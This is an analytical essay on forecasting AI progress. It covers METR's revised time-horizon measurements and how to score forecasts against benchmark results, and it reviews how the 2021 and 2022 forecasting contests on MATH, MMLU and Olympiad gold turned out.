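In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its task set, removed 15 and updated 53, for a new total of 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to hack. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

| Model | Version 1.0, minutes (95% interval) | Version 1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
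|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Older models moved down and newer ones moved up, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Extending the trend by a year multiplies the horizon by about 4.6 with the old figure and by 6.9 with the new one. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) list the switch to version 1.1 among their reasons for expecting automated programming sooner.

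METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher in Vivaria, apparently because Vivaria's scaffold suited those models better. METR has therefore published several horizons for o3: 110 minutes in the paper, 94 in version 1.0, 78 with the old tasks in Inspect, and 121 in version 1.1. All are well within the error bars, but a forecast of 100 minutes would be too high or too low depending on which figure was used to judge it.

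Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR found in March 2026 that its fitting procedure had wrongly penalized steep curves, and correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also estimated the effects of other changes in a research note that month.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Fit another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Up by up to 100% |
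| Correct for errors in task lengths | Down by perhaps 30% for the best models | Up by perhaps 20% |
| Count no task as longer than eight hours | Down by 10–15% for recent models | Smaller change |

The logistic curve is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The curve became steeper because it no longer had to account for those failures. Errors in task lengths also tend to inflate the 50% horizons of the best models, since the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. For the leading models of early 2026, the published 50% horizons were probably somewhat too high and the 80% horizons too low.

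METR's time horizons can also be too low, because METR averages only the successful human attempts, which can make a task that most people fail look shorter than it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Kwa and colleagues were likewise more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. Forecasts of how fast horizons grow can therefore be checked more reliably than forecasts of a particular horizon, as long as the task set stays the same.

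But equal multiples of human time don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily at other lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's chart therefore makes progress between 2 and 30 minutes, a range GPT-4 had already entered, look more impressive than it was.

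### How far the tasks still reach

In a February progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger task set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and that METR had stopped giving precise estimates beyond that point. Researchers could therefore no longer use the task set to tell whether a forecast of 20 hours or one of 40 hours was more accurate.

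METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Forecasts for the end of 2026, such as the LEAP experts' median of 3.4 hours for the best 80% time horizon, will now be compared with results on a different set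 of tasks from the one that existed when the forecasts were made.

METR also added tasks that a computer can't easily grade. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can most easily train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, so a time horizon based on those tasks probably overstates what models can do in work that depends on judgement.

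Even within software, the horizon depends on whose completion times are used. When Kwa and colleagues compared workers on some of METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The professionals METR times have little background on their tasks, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a new freelancer's day of work than to an experienced employee's. Horizons differ even more between fields. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

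Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used estimates converted from Epoch AI's index, so the ratios don't test METR's measurements directly, and some of the gap may come from the conversion. The ratios are still consistent with METR's own findings about messy work. Settling a forecast about what AI can do inside a company would require internal data like OpenAI's and Google's.

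## Scoring the gap between forecast and result

When the AI Digest opened its survey at the end of 2024, it told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from professional security contests, was 35%. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that this figure is the median of the respondents' individual medians. The actual best score was 82%, according to Epoch AI. The models clearly beat the forecast, but several reasonable ways of measuring the gap give different answers.

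### Points and log-odds

The simplest answer is 20 percentage points. That figure leaves out how much progress the respondents expected, so it helps to divide the actual gain by the forecast gain:

(82 − 35) / (62 − 35) = 47 / 27 ≈ 1.7.

This is a pace ratio, in which 1 would mean progress exactly on schedule.

The trouble with points is that they don't mean the same thing along the whole scale. A model that improves from 50% to 60% gets rid of a fifth of its failures. One that improves from 89% to 99% also gains ten points, but it gets rid of ten failures in every eleven. Near the bottom, a rise from 1% to 11% multiplies the successes by eleven. Log-odds allow for this. If p is the score as a fraction,

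log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while the rises from 89% to 99% and from 1% to 11% each add 2.50. The Cybench scores of 35%, 62% and 82% have log-odds of −0.62, 0.49 and 1.52, so the ratio becomes

(1.52 + 0.62) / (0.49 + 0.62) = 2.14 / 1.11 ≈ 1.9.

The ratio is higher than 1.7 because the models made their unexpected gains further up the scale, where each point removes a larger share of the remaining failures.

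Log-odds also suit benchmark scores, which tend to grow slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. If the scores follow a logistic curve, their log-odds rise at a constant rate. On that assumption, the models would have passed 62% about halfway through the forecast period.

The choice of scale can change which of two forecasts counts as worse. A forecast of 50% misses a result of 62% by 12 percentage points, while a forecast of 90% misses a result of 97% by 7. In log-odds, the first miss is 0.49 and the second is 1.28, so the second forecast is worse.

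But log-odds can exaggerate small differences between high scores. As Planned Obsolescence notes, Anthropic ran 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. Going from 19 solved tasks to 20 adds 0.10 to the log-odds, while going from 37 to 38 adds 0.72. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. One faulty task could therefore greatly change the measured error of a 95% forecast.

Both ratios also depend on the starting score, which the AI Digest wrongly gave as 35%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they didn't know during the survey that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Starting from 45%, the actual gain was 2.2 times the forecast gain in points and 2.5 times in log-odds. These higher ratios are probably unfair to the respondents, who might well have forecast more than 62% if they had known about o1's score. Starting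 from 35% is better for judging how respondents used the information they had, but it overstates how much the models improved in 2025.

A time horizon has no maximum, so it makes more sense to compare the forecast and the result as a ratio. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have reported by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40, and both figures differ from the median by roughly the same factor. By this measure, results of 12 and 48 hours would be equally large misses, because each is off by a factor of two.

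### Scores for probabilities

The two most common ways to score the probability of a yes-or-no event are the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950, and the logarithmic score. If f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (f − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln f if the event happens, and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't.

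Lower is better for both scores, though some papers define them differently. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reverses the signs so that higher is better.

The table shows both scores for the 2022 forecasts of Olympiad gold, and the scores those forecasts would have received if no AI system had won it.

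| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Brier score without a gold medal | 0.0005 | 0.0074 |
| Logarithmic score without a gold medal | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Both groups did very badly on this question, since someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The superforecasters' Brier score was only 14% worse than the experts', but their logarithmic score was 54% worse. The Brier score can't exceed 1, and anyone who gives a low probability to something that happens already scores close to 1. A forecast of 0.1% would have scored 0.998, hardly different from the superforecasters' 0.95. The logarithmic score has no upper limit and gets worse by the same amount each time a forecaster halves the probability of what then happens. It would have been 6.91 for a forecast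 of 0.1% and infinite for a forecast of zero.

People disagree about whether forecasters deserve such a heavy penalty. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, imagines an event that happens one time in ten. One forecaster always gives it a probability of zero and another always says 25%. Their average Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, so the forecaster who calls a fairly common event impossible gets the better score. Jewson concludes that people should stop using the Brier score. That seems too strong, since under the logarithmic score a single careless zero can ruin a forecaster's average however good the other answers are. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the logarithmic score makes sense when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. That difference probably matters to a planner deciding whether to prepare for a dangerous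 capability.

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters can expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Scoring by the absolute difference between f and o lacks this property. Suppose an expert believes there is an 8.6% chance that an AI system will win gold. The expected score is then 0.086 × (1 − f) + 0.914 × f, which is lowest when f is zero, so the expert would do best by claiming to be certain that no AI system will win. With the Brier score, an expert who believes the probability is p has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p.

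A prize for first place can distort forecasts even when they are graded with a proper score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments at the University of York, where players who are behind near the end have a reason to exaggerate their probabilities and hope for luck.

One question can't show which group forecasts better. If each group had repeated its forecast for fifty such events, the superforecasters would have had the better average on either score if one or two of the events had happened, and the experts if three or more had. MacKay gives a rule for how much evidence is enough. When two people's probabilities typically differ by δ over N independent questions, the difference between their average Brier scores has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N from chance alone. With a typical difference of 0.1 and 100 questions, a gap of more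 than 0.02 is convincing. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute had settled only 38 when it published its first results. With 38 questions, the gap would have to be about 0.03, and with five, about 0.09.

### Percentiles and ranges

If a forecaster gives a whole distribution, we can score the result by its percentile, which is the probability the forecaster gave to a result no higher than the actual one. For example, if METR's longest time horizon is 15 hours at the end of 2026, it will fall at the 20th percentile of Cotra's forecast. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, with about a tenth below the 10th and a tenth above the 90th. The forecaster expects too little if most results land at high percentiles, and is too confident if they cluster at both ends.

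Coverage, the share of credible intervals that contain the result, is a rougher check that needs only a range from each person. For 80% intervals, it should be about 80%. Of the 345 people who forecast Cybench, 130 also gave a valid 80% interval, and Epoch AI found that 70.0% of these intervals contained the final score. On SWE-bench Verified the share was 87.0%. The Cybench figure is respectable for a question on which the median was 20 points off, since most of these respondents had allowed for a score as high as 82%. But the 130 intervals were all scored against the same result, so they don't amount to 130 tests of calibration. A slightly higher score could have fallen outside many of them at once.

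Coverage is also easy to manipulate. A forecaster can answer "0% to 100%" four times out of five, give an absurd range the fifth time, and get perfect coverage for an 80% interval. Gneiting and Raftery therefore propose an interval score, where lower is better, that adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the result and the nearer end of the range. On Cybench, a range of 50–75% would have missed by 7 points and scored 25 + 10 × 7 = 95, while a range of 40–90% would have scored 50. If the result had been 62%, the narrower range would have scored 25 and the wider one still 50.

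The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to a full distribution. It applies the Brier score to the forecaster's probability of a result at or below each possible value, then adds up those scores along the scale. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the ordinary error in points. Someone certain of 62% on Cybench would have scored 20. Someone with the same median who thought every score from 42% to 82% equally likely would have scored 13.3. Had the result been 62%, the scores would have been 0 and 3.3. Admitting uncertainty therefore worsens the score a little when the median is right and improves it by more when the median is badly wrong.

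### Milestones that come early

An error of three years can be a large miss or a small one, depending on how far away the forecast date was. Suppose people in 2023 forecast one milestone for 2028 and another for 2047, and both arrive three years early. The first took two years instead of five, so progress was two and a half times as fast as expected. The second took 21 years instead of 24, which is close to schedule.

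Scoring only the milestones that AI has already reached can badly mislead a reviewer. Suppose eleven milestones all have a median forecast of 2030, and AI reaches one a year from 2025 to 2035. The average error is zero, so the forecaster has no bias.

| Review at the end of | Milestones reached | Average error among those reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 4.5 years early |
| 2030 | 6 | 2.5 years early |
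| 2035 | 11 | None |

The reviewer in 2026 can avoid the mistake by checking what probability the forecaster assigned to reaching each of the eleven milestones by the end of 2026. If each probability was about 18%, the forecaster expected about two milestones to be reached, which matches the actual number.

Questions with a deadline have the same problem until the deadline passes. When Binksmith and colleagues reviewed the AI Digest survey in May 2025, they had settled only two questions, both about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. Both answers were yes. A question could be settled as yes as soon as OpenAI raised a rating, but it could not be settled as no until 31 December. The Olympiad question has a similar problem. Participants forecast the year of the first gold medal, so the organisers could settle it in 2025 only because an AI system had won one. This is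 a reason not to average the 2.3% forecast with forecasts for questions whose settlement dates were fixed from the start, though it doesn't make 2.3% a good forecast.

### Two simple baselines

A forecaster's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a very simple method would have done. Studies of AI forecasts usually use two such methods as baselines. The no-change baseline assumes that the current value will stay the same, and trend extrapolation continues the past rate of change. If AI experts can't beat trend extrapolation, a planner may as well use it instead. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either baseline.

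Gneiting and Raftery describe a skill score for such comparisons. When lower scores are better and a perfect forecast scores zero, it is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. On Cybench, the no-change forecast was 35%, which was wrong by 47 points, while the respondents' median was wrong by 20. Their skill score was 1 − 20/47, or 0.57. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the best score on a benchmark can't fall. No change is therefore the lowest sensible forecast, and beating it takes little more than expecting some progress.

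Trend extrapolation is harder to beat but also harder to define. If a score rose from 60% to 80% last year, extending the trend in a straight line gives 100% this year if the score is measured in percentage points, and 91% if it is measured in log-odds. An analyst who chooses between these methods after seeing the result can make the forecasters look better or worse, so the analyst should choose the method and the period for measuring the trend beforehand.

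A forecast can also be accurate without adding any information beyond the existing trend. At the end of 2025, the highest score on Epoch AI's combined index was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Continuing that trend gives 169.5 for the end of 2026, and Cotra forecast 169. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, which was close to the trend. If the highest score is near 169 at the end of the year, Cotra will have been right to trust the trend, but the result won't show that Cotra can predict where progress will depart from it.

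Average Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable because their baselines differ. In MacKay's rain example, a forecaster who always gives the historical frequency scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. Superforecasters average 0.081 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about world events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. That score would be excellent where the baseline is 0.25 but unremarkable where it is 0.09.

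### Why five benchmarks are not five tests

A model that does better on one of the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey usually does better on the others, so the results are not five separate tests of the forecasters. Epoch AI suggests that the scores may reflect a single underlying capability.

Several studies suggest that a single number can capture most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variance as possible. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), that combination accounts for 79.4% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90.0% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a related method and finds 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single number still misses some differences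 between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis whose second component was "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's models.

Suppose each median forecast has an even chance of being too low. If the five results are independent, all five will beat their medians only once in 32 times, and a clean sweep would be good evidence that the forecasters expected too little. If the results always move together, a clean sweep happens half the time. More generally, when the surprises on n benchmarks have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as informative as that of

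n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent benchmarks.

| Correlation between surprises | Chance that all five beat their medians | Equivalent number of independent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5 |
| 0.5 (normally distributed surprises) | 17% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |

Nobody knows how strongly forecast errors on different benchmarks correlate in a given year. The studies compare old and new, small and large models, which differ so much in general ability that their scores are bound to correlate closely. Forecast errors over twelve months may correlate less. In 2025, for example, Cybench results beat the median forecast while SWE-bench Verified results fell short of it. Even with a moderate correlation, though, five benchmarks provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

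The forecasts depend on one another too. The AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that respondents' answers to most of the questions were positively correlated, so someone who expected a high score on one benchmark tended to expect high scores on the others. A respondent's rank on the leaderboard may then depend largely on one guess about the overall speed of progress. Cotra explicitly derives forecasts for individual benchmarks from the forecast of 169 on Epoch AI's index, which combined 37 benchmarks at the time. If the index ends 2026 at 180 instead, most of those forecasts will be too low, and scoring them separately will count the same mistake dozens of times.

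## Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 and how they turned out

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest to forecast how fast AI would improve. Steinhardt is a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose research group had created the MATH benchmark. People judge newer forecasts of AI abilities mainly against the historical record from this contest and the larger tournament that followed in 2022.

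### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the state of the art on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with larger payouts for the later dates.

| Benchmark | What a system has to do | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
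|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve contest mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognize actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat above the forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classify small pictures that someone has altered to fool it | 70.4% | Somewhat below the forecast |

Forecasters expected the record score on MATH to rise 5.8 points from 6.9%, but it rose 43.4 points. The pace ratio, which is the actual gain divided by the expected gain, was 7.5, or 3.9 with gains measured in log-odds. Planned Obsolescence notes that the forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. On MMLU, where the record started at 44%, the pace ratio was 1.8.

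The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four benchmarks were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so one unexpected advance could easily cause both misses. The forecasters overestimated progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system can withstand deliberate attacks.

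The MATH result also depended on timing. Google published the 50.3% score, from its model Minerva, on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters' prediction of 21% for June 2023 would still have been much too low, because Minerva's score was more than double that.

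Hypermind's software may have made the forecasters look more confident than they were, because it limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside Lifland's 90% interval. The limit doesn't explain the miss on MATH, because Lifland thought 50.3% would very likely still have been above the 95th percentile of a forecast made without it. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, made without the limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

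Almost no AI researchers put numerical forecasts on record, so it is hard to tell whether they would have done better than the forecasters. Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than that. When the group released MATH, someone told them that the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do. Sarma and colleagues summarize the first year as a failure by both AI experts and superforecasters, but the evidence about the experts consists of Steinhardt's blog post and recollections of conversations.

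### Better forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt publicly forecast what the best scores on MATH and MMLU would be on 30 June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes the method, which took one hour of a research group meeting. The group listed considerations, looked up facts and wrote down initial forecasts, then discussed and revised them.

An OpenAI paper that used a version of GPT-4 reported 69.6% on MATH, and GPT-4 itself scored 86.4% on MMLU. According to Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The median forecast was therefore slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU.

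On MATH, this forecast was better than either simple baseline. A forecast of no change would have been 50.3%, 19 points too low. Extending the previous year's gain, in either points or log-odds, would have given about 93%, 24 points too high. The same method was much more accurate on MMLU, where it gives 92% in points and 85% in log-odds, so a forecaster who happened to choose log-odds would have been almost exactly right.

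The forecasters on Hypermind did worse overall. In July 2022 their median for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt said then that this seemed too low, because combining two existing models would give about 74.2%. The Hypermind forecasts stayed open for another month, but the result still fell far outside their distribution. The Hypermind forecasters did do well on MATH. The crowd on the public site Metaculus gave forecasts close to Steinhardt's and did slightly better overall. One Hypermind forecaster suspected that Hypermind's chart of current scores had led less informed participants to guess too low.

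Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind the forecasts, which is useful when there are only two results to score. For MMLU, Steinhardt had expected most of the gain to come from larger models, and it did. For MATH, most of the improvements on Steinhardt's list happened, but the list did not include the larger datasets that developers usually use to train larger models, or the possibility that a new record-holder might be worse than Minerva in some respects. For example, OpenAI trained its model on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text at the final stage, while Google had used 26 billion for Minerva.

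OpenAI's paper also described a way of choosing among a model's answers that added about ten points on MATH, but the higher score didn't count because the method's training data broke the question's rules. If it had counted, Steinhardt would probably have looked too cautious on both benchmarks.

Sarma and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. One researcher's two forecasts and partial evidence from the 2022 tournament are weak support for that claim. The comparison is also uneven, because Steinhardt's low opinion of experts in 2021 came largely from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were formal and sometimes carried a small reward for accuracy. Steinhardt thinks the improvement may come partly from the extra effort put into formal forecasts and partly from who took part, since researchers who choose to register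 forecasts are probably better forecasters than most.

### The targets for 2024 and 2025

The Hypermind forecasters predicted 31% on MATH for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. Models passed both figures by June 2023, when the record reached 69.6%. A record can't fall, so both forecasts were already certain to be too low. The forecasters' range for 2025 was about 40% to 60%, though Hypermind's software may have narrowed it. Minerva's score fell within that range three years early.

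By 2025 the best models scored above 97% on MATH-500, a set of 500 of the benchmark's problems, though that isn't quite an official result for the full benchmark. Metaculus had its own question covering the same dates, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022). It closed in June 2025 and was due to be resolved that August, but the site still lists it as unresolved.

The forecast question may need a ruling on whether scores achieved with outside tools count. In August 2023, for example, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool that let it run code. An earlier Metaculus question about MATH excluded calculators because a program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers, but it isn't clear that the same restriction applies here. Whether tool-assisted scores count makes little difference to how the 2021 forecasts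 are judged, but it would matter a great deal to someone who had forecast 90% for 2025.

Steinhardt's second review covered only MATH and MMLU, the two benchmarks on which the forecasters had done worst. Their first-year errors on the other two were smaller, so the later reviews make the forecasts look less accurate overall than they were.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was broader than Steinhardt's contest, with 169 participants forecasting risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Participants entered initial forecasts around July 2022, tried to persuade those who disagreed with them, and then entered final forecasts around October.

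Google published Minerva's score just as participants were submitting their initial forecasts. Superforecasters at that stage gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Some may not have heard about it or may have run out of time to revise. By the final stage, at least one participant was citing Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was then 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but they gave a 5% chance to a score above 95%, while Steinhardt gave the same chance to a score above 97.5%.

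In September 2025 the organisers scored the first 38 questions whose answers were known. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities each group had given to the AI results. QuALITY, the only benchmark not already mentioned, consists of multiple-choice questions about long texts.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
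|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The institute calls these the probabilities of "the achieved outcomes". Any exact score has almost no probability, so for the three benchmarks the figures presumably mean the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, both groups' median forecasts were too low on every benchmark, but the experts did fairly well, unlike the superforecasters. The results fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, all within the middle 80%. They fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts, so two of the three were outside that range.

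The expert forecasts may come from very few people. Another question in the tournament was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Only five AI specialists answered it, compared with about 30 superforecasters. The specialists gave a 9% chance of this happening by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If similarly few specialists answered the benchmark questions, one unusually bold expert could have noticeably changed the group's forecast.

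In February 2022 Lifland opened a Metaculus forecast, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (2022), which covered only the more difficult QuALITY questions. The site shows a crowd forecast of 80.6 for the start of 2025 and a result of 69.7. The Metaculus crowd therefore overestimated performance on a benchmark that the tournament's participants had underestimated, even though its members had more recent information because they could revise their forecasts until January 2025.

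Participants' forecasts may have been low because they underestimated how much companies would spend. Both groups thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million. Writing for Planned Obsolescence in 2023, Cotra expected the figure to pass $1 billion by 2025. Anyone who assumed that developers would stop making training runs much larger had good reason to expect slower progress on benchmarks. The experts started with much higher cost forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, so the discussion may have made their forecasts on this question worse.

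### The Olympiad question

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, also gave probabilities for an Olympiad gold medal by the end of 2025. According to the Manifold prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano's was below 8% and Yudkowsky's was above 16%. Christiano was close to the tournament's experts, while Yudkowsky's probability was at least seven times the superforecasters'. Since the page gives only a lower bound for Yudkowsky, his probability may still have been well below 50%.

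Christiano and Yudkowsky's question was slightly different. It required an AI that worked under the contest's time limits and existed before the contest, which rules out a system that someone builds or adjusts after seeing the problems. Gold is a little harder to achieve under these conditions, so their numbers would presumably have been slightly higher if the question had accepted any AI performance.

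The systems that won gold in 2025 got exactly the score they needed, so one lost point would have meant silver. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI argues that the medals revealed little about progress because the problems gave the new systems almost no chance to show whether they were better than the old ones. The five problems that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved before.

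That is a good argument against treating the medal as a sudden jump in ability, but a weaker defence of the 2022 forecasts. If AI could already solve problems that hard before the contest, progress had outpaced the forecasts before the medals made it obvious. The forecasters in 2022 also had to consider methods that nobody had yet tried. Scientific American reports that three people at OpenAI began working towards the 2025 contest only a few months beforehand, with a model that could reason for hours and write proofs.

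*Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the next Olympiad, in July 2026. If the 2025 systems had narrowly missed gold, AI would almost certainly have reached it a year later. A forecast of 2.3% by the end of 2025 would then have scored very well, though a forecaster who thought gold was a decade away would still have been wrong by many years.

### The other questions

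The experts' advantage disappeared across the full set of 38 questions, most of which were not about AI. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average performance would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

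Forecasters instead overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts' lead on AI may therefore come partly from general optimism about new technology rather than from technical insight. The tournament had too few AI questions to separate the two explanations, but AI experts were again closer to the results than superforecasters were in later forecasts that Todd reviewed.

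The institute says the individual participants failed to beat the simple baselines partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen does well on such questions without knowing anything about the subject.

The experts did beat the no-change forecast on MATH. Assuming no change from autumn 2022 gave a score of 50.3%, while the experts' median forecast was 80%. The actual score was higher still, so the experts were 29.7 points closer. A planner who concluded from the overall result that experts are no better than a no-change rule would have chosen the worse forecast for the kind of question where the stakes were rising.

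The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. These medians didn't beat trend extrapolation, and the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that they beat the no-change baseline. A median works well when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. It helps much less when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as the superforecasters seem to have done on AI benchmarks. If nine of ten people expect 60% and the result is 90%, the median is still 30 points too low.

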